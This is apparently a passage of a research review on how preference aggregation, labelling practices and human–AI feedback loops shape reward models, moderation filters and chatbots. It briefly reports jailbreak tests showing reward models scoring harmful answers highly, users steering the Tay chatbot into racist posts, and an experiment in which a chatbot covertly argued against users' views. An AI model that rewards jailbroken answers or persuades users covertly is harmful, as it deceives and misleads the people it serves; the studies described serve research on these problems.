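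This problem is general. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that even unlimited comparisons are not always enough to determine which answer has the higher average value. They imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college and learns from its users' choices. Most of the users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. This spares the majority a small annoyance, but poorer students may lose their chance of affording college. The scores do follow average value when people's departures from the average are random noise of the same kind for every answer. The Pell Grant example fails this condition because opinions differ far more about the grants than about other advice.

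The hidden difference can also lie in the instructions. In a public set of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic, labellers judged half of the pairs by which answer was more helpful and half by which was less harmful, but a reward model is not given that information. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on "jailbreaks", prompts that try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful answer higher in 3.7% of cases, and one trained on both halves did so in 25.1%, because a harmful answer could now earn a good score by being helpful. However, the model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons did no better than chance at recognizing helpful answers.

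### When the Borda result fails

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Real projects don't meet these conditions, often because of decisions that labellers never see.

The choice of which answers to compare can affect which one wins. In the example, Y wins only because labellers often see Z, which is nobody's first choice. If Z made up less than 10% of the answers drawn for comparison, X would score higher than Y. Language models tend to produce many versions of the same answer, so the number of near-copies in the pool can affect the result even if nobody's opinion changes. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-copies, but someone has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as near-copies.

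Developers also choose whether to take a majority vote on each pair of answers before training, and Halpern and colleagues say many do. The scores then rank answers by how many pairwise contests they win, which is a different voting rule, known as Copeland's. X wins both of its contests and comes first. This reverses the outcome, though an engineer might regard the vote as a way to clean up noisy data.

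Reward models must also score answers that nobody has compared, so they compute scores from features that answers share. Changing one answer's score therefore changes others. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that, as a result, a simple reward model can score one answer above another even when every labeller prefers the second. Ordinary voting rules, including Borda's, never rank two answers against a unanimous preference.

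The starting model also matters, since developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from it during training. At one setting of the penalty, training multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r). In the example, this increases Y's probability relative to X's by a factor of 1.7, so if the model originally gave X twice as often as Y, it will still give X more often after training. The people who wrote the original training text can therefore outweigh the labellers.

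The same is true of direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that skips the reward model. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) shows that DPO puts answers in the Borda order if every labeller ranks all the answers and the starting model gives each answer equally often. Even then, the exact probabilities DPO assigns to the answers differ from those of a standard Borda lottery.

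Labellers may also misreport their preferences. If the 55% who like X best pretended to rank Y last, X's average win rate would stay at 55%, Z's would rise to 50% and Y's would fall to 45%, so X would win. They would need to guess how others would vote, which is hard for paid labellers working separately.

### How much average welfare training can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask how far training on comparisons can fall short of what would be best for people on average. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio, across all possible populations, of the highest average value any model could give users to the average value the method gives them. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means users could be getting half of the value that was possible.

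They assume that each person values every answer at between 0 and 1 and chooses according to a Bradley-Terry formula of their own. A number β sets how closely choices follow values. At β = 4.6, a person picks an answer worth 0 over an answer worth 1 only 1% of the time. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

when there are many possible answers. This is about 2.34 at β = 4.6.

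The proof uses a small minority with strong feelings. Suppose that 2.3% of people value answer A at 1 and all other answers at 0, while everyone else values A at 0 and each of the other answers at 0.01. The minority chooses A 99% of the time. The majority hardly cares, so it chooses the other answer over A only 51% of the time. The two effects cancel out, and every comparison in the population splits 50–50. A is worth 0.023 on average, more than twice any other answer, but nothing in the data distinguishes it from the rest.

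Some methods do worse than this minimum. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method with a reward model, ends up always giving the Borda winner if nothing ties the model to its starting point. Its distortion at β = 4.6 is then more than 2.34 but no more than about 5.5. A rival method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the minimum. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat on average in a head-to-head vote. In the example with three answers, it would always choose X.

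RLHF can do far worse when training has to stay close to the starting model. In Gölz and colleagues' example, the starting model almost never gives answer C, but most of the comparisons are between C and either A or B. The scores of A and B therefore depend almost entirely on how each does against C, not against each other. A is mildly useful to nearly everyone and B is useless to them, but a tiny minority loves B, which is enough to give B the higher score. Training can't move the model far towards C, so it moves the model from A to B. The loss in such cases can grow exponentially with β, while Nash learning keeps its guarantee.

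Haghtalab also worked on *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, in which Oko, Ulichney and colleagues traced the exponential loss to the mismatch between the answers that people compare and the answers that the starting model gives. When the two sets of answers match, the distortion of RLHF (with a limit on extreme scores) grows only in proportion to β, and no method can improve on that by more than a constant factor. Developers can therefore avoid the worst outcomes by asking people to compare answers that the model would give. All of these figures are guarantees against the worst possible population, and they don't measure how much welfare people lose with the chatbots in use.

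Developers could also collect more information from each person. With only one comparison per person, they cannot tell a population that doesn't care from one that is bitterly and evenly divided. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person are enough under fairly mild conditions, provided developers record which choices came from the same person.

A model can also give different answers to different groups. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extended the minimum guarantee to every group on a list, including groups that overlap. They tested their method by simulating one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. The method requires knowing which groups each user belongs to, and it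 protects only the groups its developers listed.

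## Experiments that vary who labels the data and what they are asked

The judgments used as fixed inputs in the mathematics depend on how the question is worded, what labellers know about the case, and who the labellers are.

### Asking about a fact or about a rule

Suppose a school bans short skirts and wants software that spots violations in photographs. It could ask labellers whether each photograph shows a short skirt and count every "yes" as a violation. Or it could show them the rule and ask whether the person in the photograph is breaking it. The answers should match, since wearing a short skirt is what breaks the rule.

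*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested this with four invented codes. Each code banned anything with at least one of three features.

| Code | Banned features | Extra violations when people judged features instead of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing at an office or school | High skin exposure; text or images; short shorts or skirts | Under 8 percentage points |
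| School meals | High sugar content; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Dogs in an apartment building | Large size; poor grooming; aggressive appearance | 15 to 20 points |
| Comments in an online forum | Negative remarks about race, religion and similar characteristics; threats; obscene language | Under 8 points |

For each code, the researchers collected 2,000 photographs or comments. In each version of the task, 20 people judged each item. In one version, people said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the rule, and the researchers counted a violation if the answer to any of the three was yes. In the other, different people read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then chose the features that justified their answer.

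Under all four codes, more items counted as violations when people judged features. The two versions produced significantly different labels for 37.8% of the meal photographs, but only 3.5% of the comments. Among meal photographs with disputed features, the figure was 63%.

Errors in reporting individual features could add up to explain part of the gap. If people wrongly report each absent feature 5% of the time, about 14% of harmless items will get at least one wrong "yes" and count as violations. But these errors can't explain all of the gap, because people who had read the rule were also less likely to report the individual features, in 11 of 12 cases.

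The researchers also tested whether the labels differed because the rule gave people useful context, since what counts as high skin exposure may depend on whether the outfit is for the office or for a party. They asked a third set of people about the features and told them the purpose, for example that the meals should be "healthy and wholesome", but did not show them the rule. These labels still differed significantly from those of the people who judged whether items broke the rule. For comments, the context increased the difference, and the share with significantly different labels rose from about 4% to 10%. Asking whether an item complied with the rule, rather than whether it broke it, made no significant difference, and neither did asking for the verdict after the features instead of before.

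Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give others the benefit of the doubt in close cases when a verdict could hurt someone. A wrong verdict about a skirt could get its wearer into trouble, while a wrong description only misdescribes a photograph. If so, the labellers were judging how serious each kind of mistake would be, as Rudner said scientists do, and requiring stronger evidence before giving a verdict that could cause harm. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not measure how people weighed the two kinds of mistake.

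The researchers then trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them on new items, treating people's judgments of whether each item broke the rule as the right answers. The classifiers trained on feature labels were less accurate and wrongly flagged more items. The loss of accuracy was about as large as that from adding 20% to 40% noise to the labels or throwing away 50% to 95% of the data. For comments, switching to labels based on the rule improved accuracy by 5.5%, compared with 2.1% from switching to a larger model. Engineers put much more work into noise, data and model size than into the wording of the question.

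This test favours one side. Someone who thinks a dress code should be applied to the letter could call the classifier trained on features consistent and the human verdicts lenient. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open which way of judging is correct, and point out that juries usually deliver a verdict without first reporting which facts they found.

The gaps are also probably larger than they would be in everyday use, because the researchers picked items in which at least one banned feature was arguably present. They did not randomly assign people to conditions. They released the tasks in batches, one condition after another, and blocked anyone who had done one version from doing another. Differences in age and gender did not explain the results, but other differences between the batches might.

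Balagopalan and colleagues cite Perspective API as an example of a system that uses factual labels to enforce rules. The labellers in the earlier Wikipedia project likewise said whether a comment contained an attack, not whether it should be removed. A website that hides comments based on such labels may be somewhat stricter than the labellers would have been if asked to apply its rules, although the gap for comments was one of the smaller ones.

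### What labellers know about the author

Labellers usually see a post without knowing who wrote it, which matters for dialects and for words whose meaning depends on the speaker. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied African American English, a dialect used by many Black Americans and some other people. Perspective API gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6%. It gave "I saw his ass yesterday", which means much the same in the dialect, a score of 95%.

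The researchers found that in two widely used collections, of about 25,000 and about 100,000 tweets, labellers had marked tweets in African American English as offensive or abusive more often than other tweets. Classifiers trained on these collections added to the disparity. Among tweets that labellers in the smaller collection had considered inoffensive, the classifier marked 46% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in the English more typical of white users.

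To test whether the missing information was the cause, the researchers had crowd workers label 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the text, another also saw the tweet's probable dialect, and the researchers encouraged a third to think about the author's likely race. Workers labeled tweets in African American English as offensive to someone 42.5% of the time with the text alone, 33.1% with the dialect and 30.1% with the prompt about race. Workers encouraged to think about race were also less likely to find the tweets offensive themselves (18.0%, compared with 26.9% with the text alone).

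The tweets were the same, so the instructions made the difference. They may have helped workers understand the tweets better, or they may have made workers want to avoid looking prejudiced, as the researchers acknowledge. About three quarters of the workers were white.

In *The Risk of Racial Bias*, the workers were mostly outsiders to the dialect. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) recruited insiders to judge reclaimed slurs, which are insults that the people they target have adopted for their own use. Twenty-one people labelled posts containing a slur against Black people, gay people or women. Each slur had 100 posts and six to nine labellers, all from the group it targets. For each post, they said whether they would want a moderation system to report it if the author belonged to the group, and whether they would if the author did not.

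For the slurs against Black and gay people, labellers tended to want fewer reports when they imagined that the author belonged to the group. Perspective API processes only the text, so its score is the same whoever the author is. For the slur against Black people, its score for attacks on identity differed from the share of labellers who wanted a report by an average of 0.14 if the author was an outsider and 0.42 if the author was Black. In effect, the filter scored every use of the word as if the author were an outsider. For the slur against women, which has become common in ordinary speech and even in brand names, the gap was slightly smaller when the author was a woman (0.18, against 0.22 for outsiders).

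However, the insiders often disagreed with each other. Their agreement was at most 0.33 on any question, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. One labeller took a tweet about women wanting "a lemonade moment" to be about Beyoncé, and another thought it was nonsense. The researchers recruited through networks for Black people, queer people and women in AI research, so their sample can't show what most Black or gay people think. The disagreement still shows that belonging to a group does not determine how a person reads its slurs.

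### Labellers' beliefs

Labellers' beliefs may predict their ratings better than their group membership does. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and then fill in questionnaires about their politics, their attitudes to free speech and race, and other views. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57), as did people with more conservative politics (−0.44). Black and white labellers did not differ significantly in their racism ratings, although Black labellers found the posts slightly more offensive.

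White and Black labellers did not differ significantly in how offensive they found posts in African American English, though the researchers had expected white labellers to find them more offensive. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, and conservative labellers rated posts in the dialect as more offensive and more racist. Hiring more Black labellers might therefore reduce the bias against the dialect less than hiring people with different views or telling all labellers about the dialect.

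Researchers can assign people a question but not their beliefs, so these findings are correlations. The evidence that such beliefs influence a working filter is also weak. For anti-Black posts, Perspective API's scores correlated at 0.29 with the ratings of people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people low in them. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the researchers call this part of their work a pilot.

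### Models trained on different groups' ratings

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examines how such differences between raters carry over into language models. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five chatbot answers to prompts related to gender. They scored every answer from 1 to 5 for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, for 27,375 ratings in all. To get plenty of objectionable answers, the researchers used a chatbot without safety filtering and, for some prompts, told it to answer as a believer in patriarchy.

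Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. These percentages come from a statistical model that adjusts for participants' other characteristics, and they aren't differences in points on the five-point scale.

The researchers then took seven fairly small language models and trained them further with DPO, separately on equal numbers of ratings from each group. The resulting models differed slightly, and the better scores came from models trained on the groups that had rated responses more harshly. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. For emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained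 on white people's ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black people's. The researchers describe these differences as roughly 3 to 5 percentage points.

Engineers' decisions had effects at least as large. The next table shows how much toxicity changed, compared with the original model, when the researchers trained on everyone's toxicity ratings but prepared them in different ways.

| How the researchers prepared the ratings | Change in toxicity |
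|---|---|
| Every rating, on the five-point scale | −0.242 |
| Every rating, reduced to three points | −0.225 |
| Every rating, reduced to agree or disagree, without neutral ratings | −0.198 |
| The average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating for each answer | −0.158 |
| One person's rating for each answer | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Using every rating instead of the majority's made a difference of 0.084, more than twice the difference between women's and men's ratings. Using five points instead of two made a difference of 0.044, about the same as the differences between groups. The training method had a larger effect than either. When the researchers trained for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159, while GRPO, a rival method, reduced it by 0.020.

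Ali and colleagues conclude that a majority vote discards information contained in raters' disagreement. That may be true, but averaging also hides disagreement and did almost as well as keeping every rating, though an average does preserve some of the strength of people's opinions. Each answer had only about three raters, who could choose among five ratings, so many answers may not have had a clear majority. Training only on unanimous answers probably did poorly because raters disagreed about roughly 85% of answers, which left very little data.

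The experiment covered one topic and used models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. It also relied on another language model, GPT-4o mini, to score the trained models' answers. GPT-4o mini agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but that figure doesn't establish whose idea of emotional awareness its scores reflected.

### How much group membership explains

The group differences in these studies are differences between averages, and people within a group also disagree a great deal. Ali and colleagues measured agreement about toxicity on the same kind of scale as before, and found 0.38 among women and the same among men. Agreement was highest among Black participants, at 0.44, and lowest among conservatives, at 0.33.

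The ecological fallacy is drawing conclusions about individuals from the average of their group. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested how much knowing a labeller's group helps predict that person's judgments. They trained a model on 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 Americans to predict each person's labels separately. They then added a component for each person's group, by gender, age, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled people into random groups of the same sizes.

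The real groups did not help. For women, the model scored 62.2 out of 100 without groups, 62.3 with the real ones and 62.4 with random ones, and none of the differences in the study was statistically significant. But the model already had about 20 labels from each person, which may have given it the same information as the person's group. The researchers also did not test race or politics.

A later study, *Beyond Demographics* (2025), did include race, along with gender, age and education. Training language models on these characteristics barely improved their predictions of individuals' ratings, while training them on each person's own earlier ratings helped much more. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculated in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* that, across three collections, no single characteristic explained more than 6.2% of the variation in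 people's labels for the same item. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups.

The choice of which groups label the data can change the majority label even when group membership explains little of the variation between individuals. Suppose 55% of group A and 45% of group B find a certain comment offensive, and the groups are the same size. Knowing a person's group then explains only 1% of the variation in labels, and two people from the same group agree 50.5% of the time, compared with 49.5% for two people from different groups. But personal differences cancel out across many labellers, while the small difference between the groups remains. If 1,000 people from each group label the comment, the majority in group A will almost certainly call it offensive and the majority in group B will almost certainly say it is not.

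Wang and colleagues found this pattern in practice when they prompted language models with labellers' characteristics and had them reason about how these might matter. Accuracy for individual labels barely changed, from 58.7% to 58.8%, but the error in predicting what share of all labellers would find an item offensive fell by about a third.

The benefit also depends on the material. Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, split a collection of hate-speech labels into training and test sets in 1,400 different ways. Information about labellers helped most when the training examples were fairly clear and the test examples were contested. It raised a standard measure of accuracy, on which 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, from 64.7 to 66.0 in one favourable case and made no difference in an unfavourable one.

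Orlikowski and colleagues are therefore right that group membership poorly predicts how an individual labeller will respond. But if a system pools enough labels, the mix of groups among the labellers can still determine the result in a close case.

### What representative labelling would require

Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* that making labels fair takes more than recruiting labellers who resemble the population, which companies and researchers often propose. One reason is that datasets often have only a few labels for each item. In the example of groups A and B, a panel of three people from group A would call the comment offensive only 57% of the time, so chance would have more influence than group membership. Another reason is that crowdsourcing sites often set no limit on how many items one person can label, which gives heavy users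 extra weight.

A perfectly random sample would still leave small groups with little influence on any one item. If one person in ten belongs to the group that a comment insults, a random panel of three will include nobody from the group 73% of the time and give the group a majority less than 3% of the time. A developer could give the group more votes on comments about its own members. Fleisig and colleagues give this some support by pointing out that people differ in how well informed they are about each case and how much the outcome affects them. But choosing the weights is a value judgment, which some methods, such as jury learning, openly leave to whoever uses the model.

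The developer must also decide which characteristics to balance. Race, age and gender are easy to record, but *Annotators with Attitudes* suggests that political and racial attitudes can matter more for some posts. Fleisig and colleagues mention earlier work in which people's social media use, and whether they considered toxic comments a problem, helped predict their labels. A panel could match the census on every usual category and still be unusually tolerant of insults. Balancing demographic groups is still worthwhile because, as Fleisig and colleagues argue, people from different backgrounds should be heard even if they often agree.

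Because recruiting enough people from every group is expensive, some researchers ask a language model to answer as a member of the group. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 openly available models with 971 human labellers who had rated how offensive, polite or intimate texts were. When the models were given no instructions about identity, their ratings were closest to those of white and college-educated people. If GPT-4o mini leans the same way, it may have favoured the models that Ali and colleagues trained on white people's ratings.

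Telling a model whom to imitate often made its ratings less like that group's. When the researchers told models trained to follow instructions to rate offensiveness as a Black person would, the similarity between the models' ratings and those of Black labellers fell by 0.074 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and by 0.087 when the instruction specified a Black woman. Black labellers rated the comments 0.052 more offensive than average, but the instruction raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, but the instruction to answer as a woman raised the models' ratings by 0.039. The models seem to have relied on a stereotype of who takes offence.

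Versions of the same models that had not been trained to follow instructions generally moved closer to the group they were imitating, so that training is a likely source of the problem. The study covers only three tasks, all in English. Developers who replaced Black labellers with a chatbot told to answer as a Black person could end up further from Black people's judgments than if they had not mentioned race.

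### From experimental labels to deployed systems

The causal evidence is strongest where researchers controlled what labellers saw. Changing the question or adding a sentence about a text's author changed the labels, and Balagopalan and colleagues showed that changing the question also changes the classifier. Comparisons between groups of people are harder to interpret, because people who differ in gender or race can also differ in education, political views and much else. Ali and colleagues can say that replacing men's ratings with women's would change a model, but not which differences between the raters would cause the change. A company deciding whom to hire as raters may only need to know that the model would change.

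The size of these effects in deployed systems is mostly unknown. Balagopalan and colleagues looked for organizations that had published how they labelled data for enforcing rules, and found only a few. Companies also make decisions that the experiments hold fixed. A website with an overly strict filter can raise its cut-off, though the filter might still rank comments in the wrong order. Many hate-speech datasets give labellers detailed definitions, whereas *Annotators with Attitudes* asked for personal opinions. Such definitions could reduce the differences between labellers and give more influence to the people who write them.

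The experiments also end once the labels are collected or the model is tested, while a deployed filter keeps affecting what people write. Chance and colleagues cite reports from Black users who censor themselves online because they expect moderation systems to suppress their posts. A filter trained on later posts would then have fewer examples of the friendly uses that the earlier filter failed to recognize.

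## Experiments on how people and the systems they train change each other

People may change their behavior when they know a system is learning from them, and seeing a system's output may shift their own judgments toward it. Either change would alter the data for the next round of training.

### People who know that they are training a system

In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) studied the first possibility with the ultimatum game, a standard economics experiment. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. They split the money as proposed if the responder accepts, and otherwise neither gets anything. People often reject offers below about 30% of the total, even though a responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero.

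In the first experiment, 213 people each played 24 rounds as the responder, accepting or rejecting offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. Half of the offers came from an AI and half from another person. The researchers told about half of the participants that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session, and showed them a picture of a webcam in every round as a reminder. They told the other participants nothing about training. Participants who thought they were training an AI rejected more of the unfair offers ($1 to $3). Whether an offer came from the AI or a person made no significant difference.

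These participants might have hoped for better offers in the later session. To test this, the researchers ran a second experiment with 339 people and told one group that only other people would meet the AI they trained. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as people who expected to meet the AI themselves, and both groups rejected them more often than people who were told nothing about training.

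Rejecting unfair offers cost participants little, however. Only one randomly chosen round counted, and it paid 5% of the responder's share, so rejecting a $3 offer put at most 15 cents at risk. Treiman and colleagues point out that people accept more unfair offers when the stakes are higher, and the effect of training an AI might not hold with larger sums.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, reported five experiments with the same general result. They also invited participants back to play again and told them that this time their choices would not train an AI. People who had trained one before kept rejecting more unfair offers, which the researchers interpret as a habit formed while training the AI.

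The researchers did not ask participants for their reasons but have suggested two explanations. In *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an article from their university, WashU, Treiman says that participants seemed to want to teach the AI fairness. Kool suggests that the experiment may have brought out an ordinary tendency to reject unfair offers, and that participants could have been "taking the easy way out" without thinking about the consequences. Treiman's explanation fits the group that trained an AI for others well, but Kool's fits the later session somewhat better, because by then there was no AI to teach. The webcam is a further complication because only the people training an AI saw it, and it may have made them feel watched.

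In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), participants trained an AI responder instead of a proposer. Some expected to make offers to it in a later session. These participants had two selfish reasons to accept low offers, because they would get the money now and the AI might learn to accept low offers from them later. Across three experiments, participants rejected unfair offers anyway. The researchers conclude that people relied more on intuition than on deliberation. The result is good evidence against selfish calculation, but people who deliberated and cared more about fairness than about a few cents would have made the same choices.

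On either explanation, people who know they are training a system do not simply behave as they usually would. Whether that makes the data worse depends on what the developer wants. Choices meant to teach the AI would mislead a company that wanted to predict which offers people will accept, but they might suit one that wanted its AI to make offers people consider fair. People may also want to teach a system to behave badly. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations, and Twitter users got it to post racist and sexist messages in less than a day.

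### Whether systems return people's biases enlarged

People whose data trains a system may have a slight bias that the system learns and passes on to its users, even though most of them are not trying to teach it anything. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) traced one such bias from people to a system and then to other people, as part of a series of experiments with 1,401 participants.

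They first showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained a neural network for recognizing images on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new sets. It classified 65% of them as more sad.

To find out why the bias grew, they trained the same network on three other sets of labels.

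| Labels used in training | Labels that were "more sad" | New sets that the network classified as "more sad" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50% | 51% |
| Correct answers, with 3% switched to "more sad" | 53% | 53% |
| Participants' answers | 53% | 65% |
| Random answers, with a slight excess of "more sad" | 53% | 100% |

The network reproduced a small bias when the other labels were accurate. When the labels were random, the faces did not help predict them, so the network gave the more common answer every time, as the comment classifier did in the earlier example of a 53% majority. The participants were right only 63% of the time, and the network's bias fell between these two cases. Inconsistent labels can therefore enlarge a bias even if nobody's views are extreme.

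Fifty new people then did the task, first alone and then with the network. In each of 300 rounds with the network, they answered, saw the network's answer, and could then change their own. Alone, they chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time. With the network, their first answers were "more sad" 56.3% of the time on average, and 61.4% in the last block of rounds. They gave these first answers before seeing the network's answers for the same faces, so they had learned to judge more like the network and were not just copying it.

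Glickman and Sharot ran the same sequence with people in place of the network. The people in the middle saw 100 of the first group's answers and then judged new faces. They chose "more sad" 54.8% of the time, which was not significantly more often than the first group. A final group that saw their answers developed no significant bias.

This comparison alone doesn't show whether people trusted the network more or its larger bias was easier to pick up. Two further groups suggest that both mattered. When the researchers presented the network's answers as another person's, the share of "more sad" answers still rose, to 55.3% in the last block. When they presented people's answers as an AI's, it rose to 54.6%. Participants changed their minds in about 32% of disagreements with what they thought was an AI, whether or not it was one, but in only 11% to 17% of disagreements with what they thought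 was a person.

The researchers did not repeat the cycle by training another network on the final group's answers, and they did not test how long the bias lasted. A system can also pass on accuracy. When people judged the direction of moving dots, an algorithm that was always right reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. An algorithm whose estimates were about 25 points too high raised people's estimates by about 2 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two effects were equally large by the researchers' measures.

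Glickman and Sharot also tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When they asked it for photographs of a financial manager, 85% of the results showed white men. Participants chose who was most likely to be a financial manager from six people, each with a different combination of race and gender. They picked the white man 32% of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38% afterwards. A comparison group that saw abstract patterns instead went from 28% to 27%. Besides the people whose pictures trained the generator, Glickman and Sharot mention the company's content moderation as a possible source of its bias.

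People can also learn from a system that contradicts their stereotypes. Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025), in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, had 782 people choose character traits to match their first impressions of strangers' faces. On their own, participants tended to choose traits stereotypical of each gender, such as warmth for women and competence for men. The researchers then added recommendations supposedly from an AI. Recommendations that fitted the stereotypes increased participants' bias, and those that contradicted the stereotypes reversed it.

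In the second experiment, participants adopted 46% of the bias in stereotypical recommendations but only 29% of the bias in counter-stereotypical ones. They particularly resisted recommendations that gave men stereotypically female traits. The gap was smaller, and no longer statistically significant, when the language model GPT-3.5 worked the recommended traits into a short description of the person. Neutral descriptions eliminated participants' bias when the researchers instructed GPT-3.5 to use the recommended traits word for word, but not when they left the wording open.

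Allan and colleagues set the bias themselves, so their experiments cover only half of the loop, the system's effect on people. Participants could also see the recommendations while choosing, and may have followed them without changing their view of men or women. But the results do show that a developer can reduce a bias as well as reinforce it, so whoever corrects a system's outputs has some influence over its users' later judgments.

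### Influence in everyday use

In all of these experiments, participants saw the system's answer to the question they were working on, often hundreds of times in a row. Chatbot users, by contrast, choose their own topics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much influence a chatbot has under these conditions.

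Researchers built a chatbot service much like the commercial ones and paid people to use it. After giving them four weeks to get used to it, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups. For one group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally over the next eight weeks. The other two groups used an ordinary version for the same eight weeks, and one of them then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

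Eight weeks of covert argument moved people's attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's views differ). That is about 1 percentage point of support for a payment of $1,500 a month, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The single open conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

One reason for the difference is that the chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, although the researchers had picked a topic related to everyday worries about work and money. When few users had encountered the arguments after five weeks, the researchers added suggested topics and an economic news story to the service, but 40% of the group still never saw basic income mentioned. Rarity can't fully explain the difference, though. The third of users whose earlier conversations had offered the most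 openings encountered the arguments more than twice as often as the third with the fewest, yet their views moved no further. The mentions were also short, typically 54 words in a conversation about something else, compared with 212 words in the open conversation.

Users in the covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder might persuade more people but would probably also lose more users.

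Chatbots can argue well despite the weak result. In experiments reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and raised nearly three times as much for charity as professional canvassers. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that such effects have not shown up outside studies. The experiment by Velez and colleagues helps explain why, although it was also a study, and its participants knew they might encounter persuasive material. It covered one topic and changed only the chatbot's instructions, not its training.

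It also didn't test the loop that Glickman and Sharot describe, because the chatbot argued against what users already thought. A system that has learned people's biases may instead tell them what they are inclined to believe, which could be easier to accept and harder to notice. Still, Velez and colleagues show that effects from 300 consecutive rounds of a laboratory task can't be assumed to carry over to ordinary use, where a given subject may not come up for weeks.

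### Models of the long run

These experiments lasted a few months at most, so researchers use mathematical models to work out what many rounds of retraining could do. The models' results follow from their assumptions and are not observations of deployed systems.

Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, consider a model that tags photographs on the internet. Some people write their own tags and others let the model do it, and developers then collect all the photographs to train the next version. If S(t) is the training data in round t, the rule is

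S(t) = S(t − 1) ∪ H(t) ∪ F(t).

H(t) is a set of m new examples labelled by people, F(t) is a set of k new examples labelled by the latest model, and ∪ combines the sets.

Suppose that two thirds of the women in a collection of hospital photographs are nurses, one third are doctors, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. A model that always gives the more likely answer will label all of them nurses. If it labels enough new photographs of women to double the collection, the share labelled "nurse" rises from 67% to 83%. If the collection doubles this way again, with no new labels from people, the share reaches 92%. A model that labelled a random two thirds of the women as nurses would keep the share at 67%, but it would make more mistakes about individual women.

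Taori and Hashimoto define δ as the largest expected gap between the bias in a model's outputs and the bias in the data that trained it. They prove that if δ does not increase as the data grow, the expected bias never moves further from that of the original human data than

((m + k) / m) × δ.

This limit is 2δ if people supply half of the new labels and 10δ if they supply a tenth. If they supply none, the formula gives no limit. With δ at 3 percentage points, the bias could grow by up to 6 points when people supply half of the labels and 30 points when they supply a tenth. In the face experiment, the gap between the labels and the network's output was roughly 12 points. With δ at that level and people supplying a tenth of the labels, the limit is 120 points, which is too high to exclude any possible amount of growth.

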